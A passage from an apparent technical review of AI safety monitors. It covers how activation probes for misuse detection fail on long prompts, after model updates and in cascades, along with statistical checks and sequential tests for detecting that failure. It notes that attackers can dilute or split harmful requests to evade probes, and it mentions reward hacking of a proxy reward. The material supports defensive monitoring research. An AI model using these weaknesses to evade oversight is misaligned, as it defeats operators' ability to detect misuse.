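The result therefore does not show that caution generally makes hacking worse, even for this family of models. Simple examples do establish the weaker claim that staying close to a trusted model does not guarantee safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs a policy with a true reward of 0.31 and a proxy that greatly overrates one of the policy's most common outputs. A method allowed to make only small changes to the policy still exploited this error, ending with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

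Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits only the amplification factor in the bound by Tang and colleagues, so the reward model's initial error can still be large. The reward models in *Pessimism's Paradox* were trained on general chat but scored mathematics, so they may have been unreliable before the policy changed.

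## A misuse detector moved from short prompts to long ones

When users start pasting whole code repositories into their prompts, a misuse detector receives very different data, even though nobody is training against it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built detectors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind trained most of them only on short prompts and a few conversations, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (words or parts of words). One standard design missed 14% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long prompts.

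The detectors are probes. As Gemini 2.5 Flash processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. The probe reads the vectors from a layer halfway through the model and turns them into one score, with higher scores meaning an attack is more likely. Gemini computes these vectors anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, though it depends on the model it reads. Checking every prompt with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service.

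### How averaging hides a short passage

The simplest probe scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations, then averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score 10, all other tokens score −5, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. If a prompt of n tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, its average is

(100 × 10 − 5 × (n − 100))/n = 1,500/n − 5.

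The average score is 2.5 for a 200-token prompt, so the probe flags it. At 300 tokens the average is zero. At 900,000 tokens it is −4.998, almost the same as the −5 for a prompt with no harmful request. The probe would convert −4.998 to a 0.7% probability of an attack.

An attention probe calculates a relevance value for each token and weights the token in proportion to the exponential of that value. Even irrelevant tokens therefore get a little weight, and a long prompt has many of them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that if the highest and lowest relevance values differ by δ, no token in a prompt of n tokens can have a weight above e^δ/n.

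In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the average δ across the model's own attention heads was 5.7. With that value, 100 harmful tokens could receive up to 97% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a prompt of 900,000. A probe with a δ of 15 could give them over 99% even in the longer prompt. A probe can therefore avoid dilution at this length, but training on short prompts does little to push it toward such a large δ.

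Taking a maximum instead of an average prevents dilution. The MultiMax probe that Kramár and colleagues designed has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each, so extra harmless text can never lower the total, but it can raise it. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to cause a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

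Two designs combine averages with a maximum. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues keep a running average in which the newest token always counts for half, and use its highest value. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. A harmful passage is then averaged only with the text immediately around it.

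### A test in which every set is different

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made every test set different from their training and validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts in the validation set had nothing to do with coding, while those in the main test set were all about coding. Other test sets contained harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and conversations that turn malicious only after several messages.

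The researchers made long prompts by attaching coding questions or harmful requests to related code repositories. They put each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Each probe's threshold was set to minimize a weighted error on the validation data, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. False alarms on ordinary prompts count so heavily because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that misses 8.6% of attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts will, in a million prompts, catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts.

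The researchers also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. But the validation data contained only short prompts, so neither step could reveal a problem with long ones.

### Errors on short and long prompts

The table shows how often each detector missed attacks and flagged ordinary prompts. The last two rows show language models prompted to detect attacks.

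| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, windows of ten | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
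| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The averaged linear probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so at its threshold it hardly distinguished them. The attention probe flagged 12% of long attacks and no ordinary long prompts. Its scores may have fallen on all long prompts while still ranking many attacks above harmless text. If so, a lower threshold for long prompts would have caught more attacks, but Kramár and colleagues don't report testing this.

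Designs that take a maximum over single tokens made the opposite error. One 20-head version of MultiMax missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe kept both kinds of error low, even though it was trained without long prompts.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The retrained probe's miss rate was 1.3% and the selected probe's was 3.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test used 231 prompts. If so, the selected probe missed seven and the retrained one about three.

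No design was best on every shift. The linear probe with a running average missed 5% of the attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 26% for the selected probe. But it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe and 3% for the attention probe.

A single combined error can hide such failures. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet the paper reports a weighted test error of 3.5% for it, slightly lower than Flash Lite's 3.7%. These weighted errors are also hard to check. Applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives 7.3% for the attention probe and 6.7% for Flash Lite, which puts Flash Lite ahead.

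### Passing middling scores to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies the prompts in between. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) uses the same rule within a single probe, adding more complex terms to the calculation only while the score remains uncertain.

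With the best pair of thresholds, about 8% of cases went to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The cascade's weighted error, which the paper shows only on a chart, was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending a random 8% of cases to Flash would have lowered the probe's error only to about 2.6%, so the cases with middling scores must have included many of the probe's mistakes.

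The paper also reports that a cascade achieved a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, that cascade would send about 2% of them to Flash, so the figure may refer to a different pair of thresholds.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking them. They also found the best thresholds by trying many pairs on the test data, which favours the cascade. The cascade doesn't guarantee any error rate, unlike the chain of judges in *Trust or Escalate*.

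The width of the band between the thresholds sets the cascade's trade-off between calls to the expensive model and missed attacks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that, in a similar system, a narrower band reduced these calls but let more attacks through.

### When the probe is confidently wrong

A cascade of this kind relies on the probe's mistakes having middling scores. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derive the ideal rule in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, which is to pass on a case if the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than a set penalty for using the second model. A rule based only on the first model's confidence works equally well if it ranks cases in the same order as the ideal rule. They list distribution shift as one reason it may do worse.

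The averaged probe in the earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose the cascade passes prompts that score between −2 and 2 to the language model. A prompt containing a 100-token harmful request falls in this band if the whole prompt is between about 214 and 500 tokens long. If the prompt is longer, the cascade treats it as harmless without passing it to the language model. At 900,000 tokens it scores −4.998, and a wholly harmless prompt scores −5. A band wide enough to include the 900,000-token prompt would in practice send almost every harmless prompt to the language model too.

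The band therefore catches cases where dilution makes the probe's score uncertain, but not cases where it makes the probe confidently wrong. The published cascade's low error is consistent with this, because the cascade used the selected probe, whose windows largely prevent dilution. Kramár and colleagues report only the cascade's combined error, so we don't know how many of the long attacks that the probe missed went to Flash.

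A more complex rule that uses only the probe's output would have the same problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the first model's probabilities, when the second model would do better. This helped when they trained image classifiers on data in which some classes were rare and tested them on equal numbers of each class. But such a network would receive almost the same number for the diluted prompt as for a harmless one. The rule needs other information, such as the prompt's length. A developer could send every prompt above a certain length to the language model, but those prompts also take the most compute to check.

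Probes that take a maximum can make the opposite error, confidently flagging a long harmless prompt because a few odd tokens score very high. A cascade with two thresholds flags that prompt without consulting the stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues instead use one threshold and send everything above it to the stronger model, which can correct false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar production system, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. It uses a fortieth of the baseline classifier's computation and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Neither design catches an attack that the first stage confidently treats as harmless, and people trying to evade detection can exploit this.

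Even when the probe forwards a long prompt to the second model, the cascade helps only if that model classifies the prompt more accurately than the probe does. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of long attacks, but Flash Lite missed 55%, so a cascade with Flash Lite would correct far fewer of the probe's mistakes on long prompts.

Specialized safety models have the same weakness at much shorter lengths. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 configurations of language models trained to detect them. On average, the models caught 76% of the passages in texts of about 250 words and 25% in texts of about 32,000 words. When the long text was filled with copies of the unsafe passage instead, the models still caught 68%. Dilution by harmless text therefore explains most of the loss, and length itself a smaller part.

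Even without a distribution shift, a cascade is limited by the mistakes its models share. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge made 75 errors on a benchmark. GPT-6, the stronger model that handled the cases it passed on, made 15 of the same errors, so no choice of threshold could have corrected them.

### Testing each expected shift by name

Kramár and colleagues used validation data that differed from the training data, because the ordinary prompts came from another Google product. That difference was unrelated to length, so good validation results did not show whether the detector would work on long prompts. Before deployment, developers should therefore list the changes they expect, such as longer prompts, longer conversations or more questions about security, and measure missed attacks and false alarms separately for each.

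Such a test can be small if the failure is large. On 20 long attacks, the attention probe would have missed about 18 on average, and the selected probe fewer than one. Testing on long prompts is much easier than training on them, since the developer needs to run each finished probe only once per prompt. Measuring the false alarm rate takes more data, because a rate of 1% produces only about two false alarms in 200 prompts.

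Developers also need fresh examples once they have used a test to choose a design. Kramár and colleagues chose their probe after comparing the designs' test results, so its reported error rates may be somewhat too low. They also tried AlphaEvolve, an automated search that generated about 2,500 designs. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks, but the search had used errors on long prompts as part of its feedback, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can handle an unfamiliar shift.

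A named shift can also be too narrow. The long attacks in this study each contained one short harmful request surrounded by code, which suits a probe that looks for the highest-scoring window. A real attacker might split the request into parts that each look harmless and scatter them through the code. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, which is a reason to test split requests separately.

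## A detector's threshold after the model beneath it is updated

A probe reads the activations of a specific language model, so replacing that model changes the probe's input even if users keep sending the same prompts. Suppose an operator sets a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the provider releases a new version of the model. If the new activations have the same number of dimensions, the probe still runs, but its false-positive rate may no longer be 1%.

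In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when the operator updates the model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 daily false alarms to about 151,000.

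### Why a stable ranking can hide the damage

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. The threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 9% of harmless prompts exceed it. The AUROC doesn't change, because all the scores rose by the same amount. If every score falls by one standard deviation instead, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04%.

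The detection rate moves in the same direction as the false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread as those of harmless prompts and a mean 2.5 standard deviations higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The probe then catches 57% of harmful prompts before the update, 88% after the rise in scores and 20% after the fall. An operator who tested only harmful prompts would mistake the rise for an improvement.

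A change in spread has a similar effect. If the mean of the harmless scores stays the same but their standard deviation grows by half, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6%.

### Eighteen comparisons over sixteen updates

Shire and Kim studied 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first phase covered seven updates. Six went from a base model, trained only to continue text, to the developer's chat version, and the seventh went from base Llama 3 to base Llama 3.1. They repeated two of these updates on a second dataset, for a total of nine comparisons. The second phase covered nine updates, eight of them between models that already had some chat training. Four of the nine were new releases, and five were successive steps in training a chat model.

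For each comparison, the researchers trained linear probes on labelled prompts and chose the layer with the best AUROC before the update. They set the threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts in the first phase and 5,000 in the second. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten score above the threshold, so the threshold depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. The researchers therefore repeated each measurement over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts and averaged the results.

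A threshold counted as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the first phase, eight of the nine thresholds became too strict. In the second, two became too strict, one became too lax and six stayed within the limits. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons. The table shows seven of these comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
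|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% and 79% | 0.917 and 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% and 68% | 0.920 and 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71% and 90% | 0.973 and 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% and 57% | 0.916 and 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% and 43% | 0.909 and 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, next step of chat training | 1.05 | 83% and 84% | 0.986 and 0.986 |
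| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% and 37% | 0.978 and 0.973 |

The detection rate doubled in the first row, and the probe lost half of its detections in the last row, yet AUROC changed by a similarly small amount in both. A single case of lost detections doesn't show how often updates make a threshold too lax.

The two phases don't show which kinds of update are safer, because they differ in several ways. In the first phase, all models received raw text, while in the second, the chat models received prompts in their usual chat format. Some updates also changed that format or the model's configuration. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging them over the user's message, two different second-phase thresholds became too lax and none became too strict.

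Running the same model on different hardware or with different numerical settings has a much smaller effect. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) kept the weights of three models fixed and changed only the batch size and numerical precision. The probes changed 0.076% of their verdicts on prompts. Verdicts on generated text were less stable because rounding differences sometimes led the model to write different words. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed.

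### What the registered predictions tested

Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions as dated entries in their own repository rather than in a public registry. Sixty-nine predictions held, 24 failed, five were unsupported, three were refuted, and six had no verdict. They did not predict the counts of strict and lax thresholds, because they chose that classification after seeing the scores.

The most important registered test was whether changes in the mean and standard deviation of the scores could explain the change in the false-positive rate. For each of the nine second-phase updates, at seven layers, the researchers rescaled the harmless prompts' old scores to the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. Many of those rates had hardly moved, which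 makes them easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full adjustment succeeded in 17 and the mean alone in nine. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it explains the damage but cannot forecast it.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and on two sets of safety data, and in every case the damage was largest after the shortest run, of 25 steps. This did not support the prediction that longer fine-tuning would do more damage. The content of the training mattered more than its length. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety set that did not overlap with the test prompts, and 1.6 times its target with general instructions. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, though the researchers regard this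 as an interpretation.

Starting with a looser threshold does not solve the problem. At a 5% target, five of the 18 thresholds became too strict and one too lax, fewer than at 1%. This is partly arithmetic, because a rise of one standard deviation in the scores multiplies a 1% rate by nine but a 5% rate by only five. The increase from 5% still affects more prompts. In the worst case at the 5% target, the probe flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts after the update.

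### Three ways to check for damage

An operator could check a probe after an update by measuring its AUROC again. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) considers a probe stale if its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. None of the paper's 18 probes was stale by these criteria.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general test for a changed distribution, compares the detector's scores on stored harmless prompts before and after the update. For every possible score, it calculates the share of prompts at or below that score before the update and the share after. It reports a change if the largest difference between the two shares is more than chance would explain.

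The remaining check estimates the false-positive rate. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and uses a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation to estimate the share of scores above the threshold. Suppose the old scores had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was 0.65. If the new scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2.4, that threshold is 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean. The estimated rate is 6.4%, more than six times the target, so the check raises an alarm.

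Shire and Kim compared these checks on 156 cells, each a combination of one first-phase update, one dataset and one layer. On average, about 103 were damaged and 53 were not. They judged damage on harmless prompts that the checks had not used. The table also includes a direct count of the stored prompts above the threshold.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
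| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises so many false alarms because it responds to changes anywhere in the distribution. With 1,000 scores from before the update and 1,000 from after, at the usual 5% significance level, it raises an alarm when the largest difference between the cumulative distributions exceeds about 6 percentage points. If every score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, that difference is 8 points, but the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.7%. The test can also miss a large increase in the false-positive rate. If 2% of harmless prompts move from just below the threshold to just above it, the rate triples, but the distributions differ by only 2 points.

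The estimated rate does better because it measures the quantity that the operator promised to keep at 1%. This advantage is partly built into the comparison, since Shire and Kim defined damage by the false-positive rate. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues' 2022 paper, was slightly better than the estimate at ranking damaged cells above undamaged ones (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), but it flagged only 48% of damaged cells at the cutoff in use. The estimate was also less reliable for some models, and for Qwen2.5 it caught only about one of three damaged layers.

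A check that uses only harmless prompts cannot show whether the detector still tends to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. If an update gave both groups the same distribution of scores, the false-positive rate could stay at 1% while the detection rate fell to 1%. The AUROC would drop to 0.5, so the AUROC rule would detect the failure.

Duan found such losses after freezing probes for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and private information, and then updating the two models the probes read. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in no more than 3.3% of cases with any method. Lightweight fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Shire and Kim saw smaller losses in their own fine-tuned models and could not explain the difference. Duan's figures cover several layers of each model, while Shire and Kim's 18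 main comparisons use only the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they saw the AUROC fall by as much as 0.11.

### What resetting the threshold restores

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can keep the same probe, score the stored harmless prompts with the new model, and set a new threshold at the top 1% of those scores. In the nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

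Those figures are averages over many random divisions of the data. With 1,000 stored prompts, the false-positive rate after a single reset has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so it could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. Under the rank rule from split conformal prediction, the probe flags only prompts that score above the 991st lowest of the 1,000 stored scores. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1% on average, provided that the stored prompts are exchangeable with later harmless ones.

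The stored prompts must therefore resemble the harmless prompts that users send. They should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on the main dataset rose by a factor of only 1.17, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of these dangerous-sounding prompts.

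Security systems already use a similar procedure. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, converts a detector's raw scores into false-positive rates and repeats the conversion at every release. An operator can then keep the same rules, such as blocking at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and sending an alert at 1%, even though the raw scores change. The method uses only harmless samples because they are plentiful and change more slowly than attacks.

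Unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute for harmless prompts when setting a new threshold. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and a probe flags 70% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, which is about 1.7% of all traffic. If the harmful share has risen to 5% when the operator sets a new threshold to flag the same 1.7%, the probe can flag at most 34% of the harmful prompts. In Shire and Kim's test of this situation, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

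Even with suitable prompts, resetting the threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. For Mistral-7B, the update raised detection from 40% to 79%, and the reset lowered it to 35%. On the second dataset, the rate was 71% before the update and 63% after the reset. In the other seven comparisons, it stayed close to its old value or rose. Scores on the harmless prompts don't show whether detection has fallen. In the bell-curve example, the probe would catch 57% of harmful prompts if they scored 2.5 standard deviations above harmless ones, but only 9% if they scored one standard deviation above, and the new threshold would be the same in both cases.

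Labelled harmful prompts from before the update can reveal this difference. The update changes the model's activations but not what a prompt asks for, so the labels remain valid. The operator only needs to run the old prompts through the new model. About 100 prompts would measure the detection rate to within 10 percentage points, enough to notice a fall from 74% to 37%. This doesn't work for a verifier that judges the model's answers, because the new model's answers are different and the old labels don't apply to them. Old prompts also can't show how well the probe detects new kinds of attack. Measuring that requires fresh labels and the continuous tests covered in the next section.

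Operators also need to protect the stored prompts and be able to trust the source of the update. Shire and Kim found that tampering with the prompts or the update can reduce detection, sometimes without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

Another repair, realignment, leaves the threshold alone and changes the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe can be used on them. Judged by AUROC, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes that Duan tested it on. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their updated and fine-tuned models and measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. With one kind, the rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with the other, in 13 of them. An operator who realigns the activations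 therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate.

### Probes that transfer between models

Whether a probe can be reused depends on the property the user needs. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and Tsatsos concludes that these probes can be reused.

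That conclusion is compatible with Shire and Kim's. Both papers cover the update of Llama-3.1-8B from base to chat model, and in both the AUROC rose slightly. Shire and Kim also measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold and found that it had roughly doubled.

Tsatsos found a similar problem at the probes' default threshold, a 50% estimated probability of harm. The probes flagged many harmless prompts that sound harmful, 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% in another.

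The updates also rotated the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts, by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the rotation did not predict how well a probe transferred. A linear probe measures activations along only one direction, so movement at right angles to that direction leaves its scores unchanged.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes probes that still work when moved to a model with a different number of layers or a different activation size. The method runs a few hundred anchor prompts through every model. For each new prompt, it joins the activations from all layers into one vector and measures the angle between that vector and each anchor's. With 300 anchors, the probe always receives 300 angles, whichever model produced them. Moving the probe to another model requires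 running the anchors through that model, but no new labels.

On average, the transferred probes' margin over chance in AUROC was at least 85% of the margin for a probe trained on the new model. Bakker and Louizos tested probes from several labelled models on one another's models and transferred the probe that did best. The same approach failed on some models outside that group. A transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, when predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the information.

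Fine-tuning also degraded anchored probes less than ordinary ones. Across several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points of AUROC on average, while ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1.

These results mostly concern ranking. Transfer did more harm when the false-positive rate was fixed at 10%. On mathematics, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78, while the share of correct solutions that the probe identified at that fixed rate fell from 49% to 39%. Measuring this share still requires finding the threshold that gives a 10% rate on the new model. The paper does not report the false-positive rate when the old threshold is reused on the new model, so an operator would still have to set a threshold using the new model's scores.

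## Raising an alarm while a verifier is in use

An operator knows when a provider updates a model and can run a check that day. Other changes come without warning. The shop with the chatbot might shorten its refund period, and the judge that scores the replies would keep applying the old rule. To catch this, the operator can have a person audit a few randomly chosen verdicts every day and raise an alarm when too many are wrong. It is hard to decide how many is too many when the operator looks at the results every day and has no fixed end date.

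### Why repeated tests give false alarms

If the judge has not changed, a significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time someone runs it. An operator who tests each day's audits separately therefore has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 79% chance within 30 days. Testing all the audits collected so far makes false alarms build up more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but chance fluctuations will still eventually produce a significant result at any fixed level.

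*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) reports a simulation of a standard test at the 10% level. The false alarm rate was about 10% when the test was run once, but it soon rose well above that when the test was repeated as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among all future tests, for example by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². The hundredth test would have to reach a significance level of 0.0003%, so a change that began on that day would be very hard to detect. This correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between the tests.

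### A test that works like a bet

A betting test avoids the problem. Suppose the operator tolerates a 10% error rate and starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each audit, the operator stakes a fifth of the current wealth on the verdict being wrong, at odds of nine to one, which are fair if 10% of verdicts are wrong. An error multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.8. The operator raises the alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

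If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1.

If the error rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. So as long as the judge stays within the limit, the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. Suppose many operators with such judges play this game, each stopping if their wealth reaches 20. Their average wealth is at most 1. If a share q of them has reached 20, those operators contribute at least 20q to the average, so q is at most 1/20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the operator looks. This is known as Ville's inequality.

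At a true error rate of 30%, the wealth grows quickly. The average change in its logarithm per audit is

0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.309 − 0.156 = 0.153.

For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm must rise by ln 20 = 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 3.0/0.153 = 20 audits. Six errors in 20 audits give a wealth of 2.8⁶ × 0.8¹⁴ = 21.2. Errors in all of the first three audits would also be enough, since 2.8³ is 22.

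The size of the stake determines which error rates the test can detect. A stake of one fifth of the wealth breaks even at an error rate of about 18%, so at 15% the wealth tends to shrink even though the judge is over the limit. The best stake for an error rate of 15% is about 5.6% of the wealth, and even then the alarm takes around 245 audits. The operator doesn't know the true rate in advance, but may adjust the stake after every audit. The guarantee holds as long as each stake is fixed before the next result is known.

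A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. If the judge makes ten errors in its first 200 audits, the wealth falls to about 10⁻¹⁴. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 230 more audits instead of 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy: start a new test at every audit and raise the alarm when any test reaches the threshold.

The guarantee is now that the average number of audits before a false alarm is at least the threshold. For a threshold of 20, that is only 20 audits. With a threshold of 1,000, the average is at least 1,000 audits, and a jump to 30% takes about 45 audits to detect.

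### Ignoring harmless shifts

The betting test responds only to errors, so it does not raise an alarm when the traffic changes but the judge remains as accurate as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that this is what an operator needs. Many earlier monitors raised an alarm at any departure from the source distribution, so they would have done so for a new kind of question even if the judge handled it well.

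The method compares an upper confidence bound on the source error, calculated once from labelled source data, with a lower confidence bound on the error in use. The lower bound is updated as audits come in and is valid at all times simultaneously. It can be computed by running a betting test for each possible error rate and ruling out every rate whose test has reached its threshold. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. In one simulation with 1,000 source labels, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured source error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound therefore had to exceed the measured source error by about 7.5 points to raise an alarm.

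In one test, a classifier trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given altered ones, and the monitor checked for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only one alteration, shifting the digit sideways or up and down, was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. A second test added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored prediction sets meant to miss the correct label at most 10% of the time. Only the densest fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerated 5 points.

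When the distribution keeps drifting, the method monitors the average error since the start, which can be slow to react. Suppose a judge's error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, and the limit is 15%. The average since the start does not pass 15% until 333 cases after the jump, so the alarm would be delayed that long even if the average were measured perfectly.

The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs true labels for a random sample of the cases in use. These labels may arrive late, which delays the alarm. If people audit only the verdicts that the verifier was unsure about, the measured error is a poor estimate of the error on the rest.

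### Reading the error off the judge's confidence

Labelling is the main burden of running such a monitor, and several methods try to avoid it. Average thresholded confidence, the method by Garg and colleagues that the previous section used to check updated probes, estimates the error on unlabelled target cases from their confidence scores. Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled source cases. The method sets a confidence cut-off, say 0.62, so that 100 of the 1,000 cases fall below it. These need not be the 100 cases the judge got wrong, because only the numbers have to match. If 180 of 1,000 target cases then fall below 0.62, the estimated target error is 18%.

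This worked well on many image and text datasets. For one network, after standard calibration on source data, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of the ImageNet photographs. For a language model that classified Amazon reviews, they were off by 1.6 points. When the target contained subtypes of animals or objects that were missing from the training data, the estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points, which was still better than the 22 to 30 points from using the model's average confidence as the estimate.

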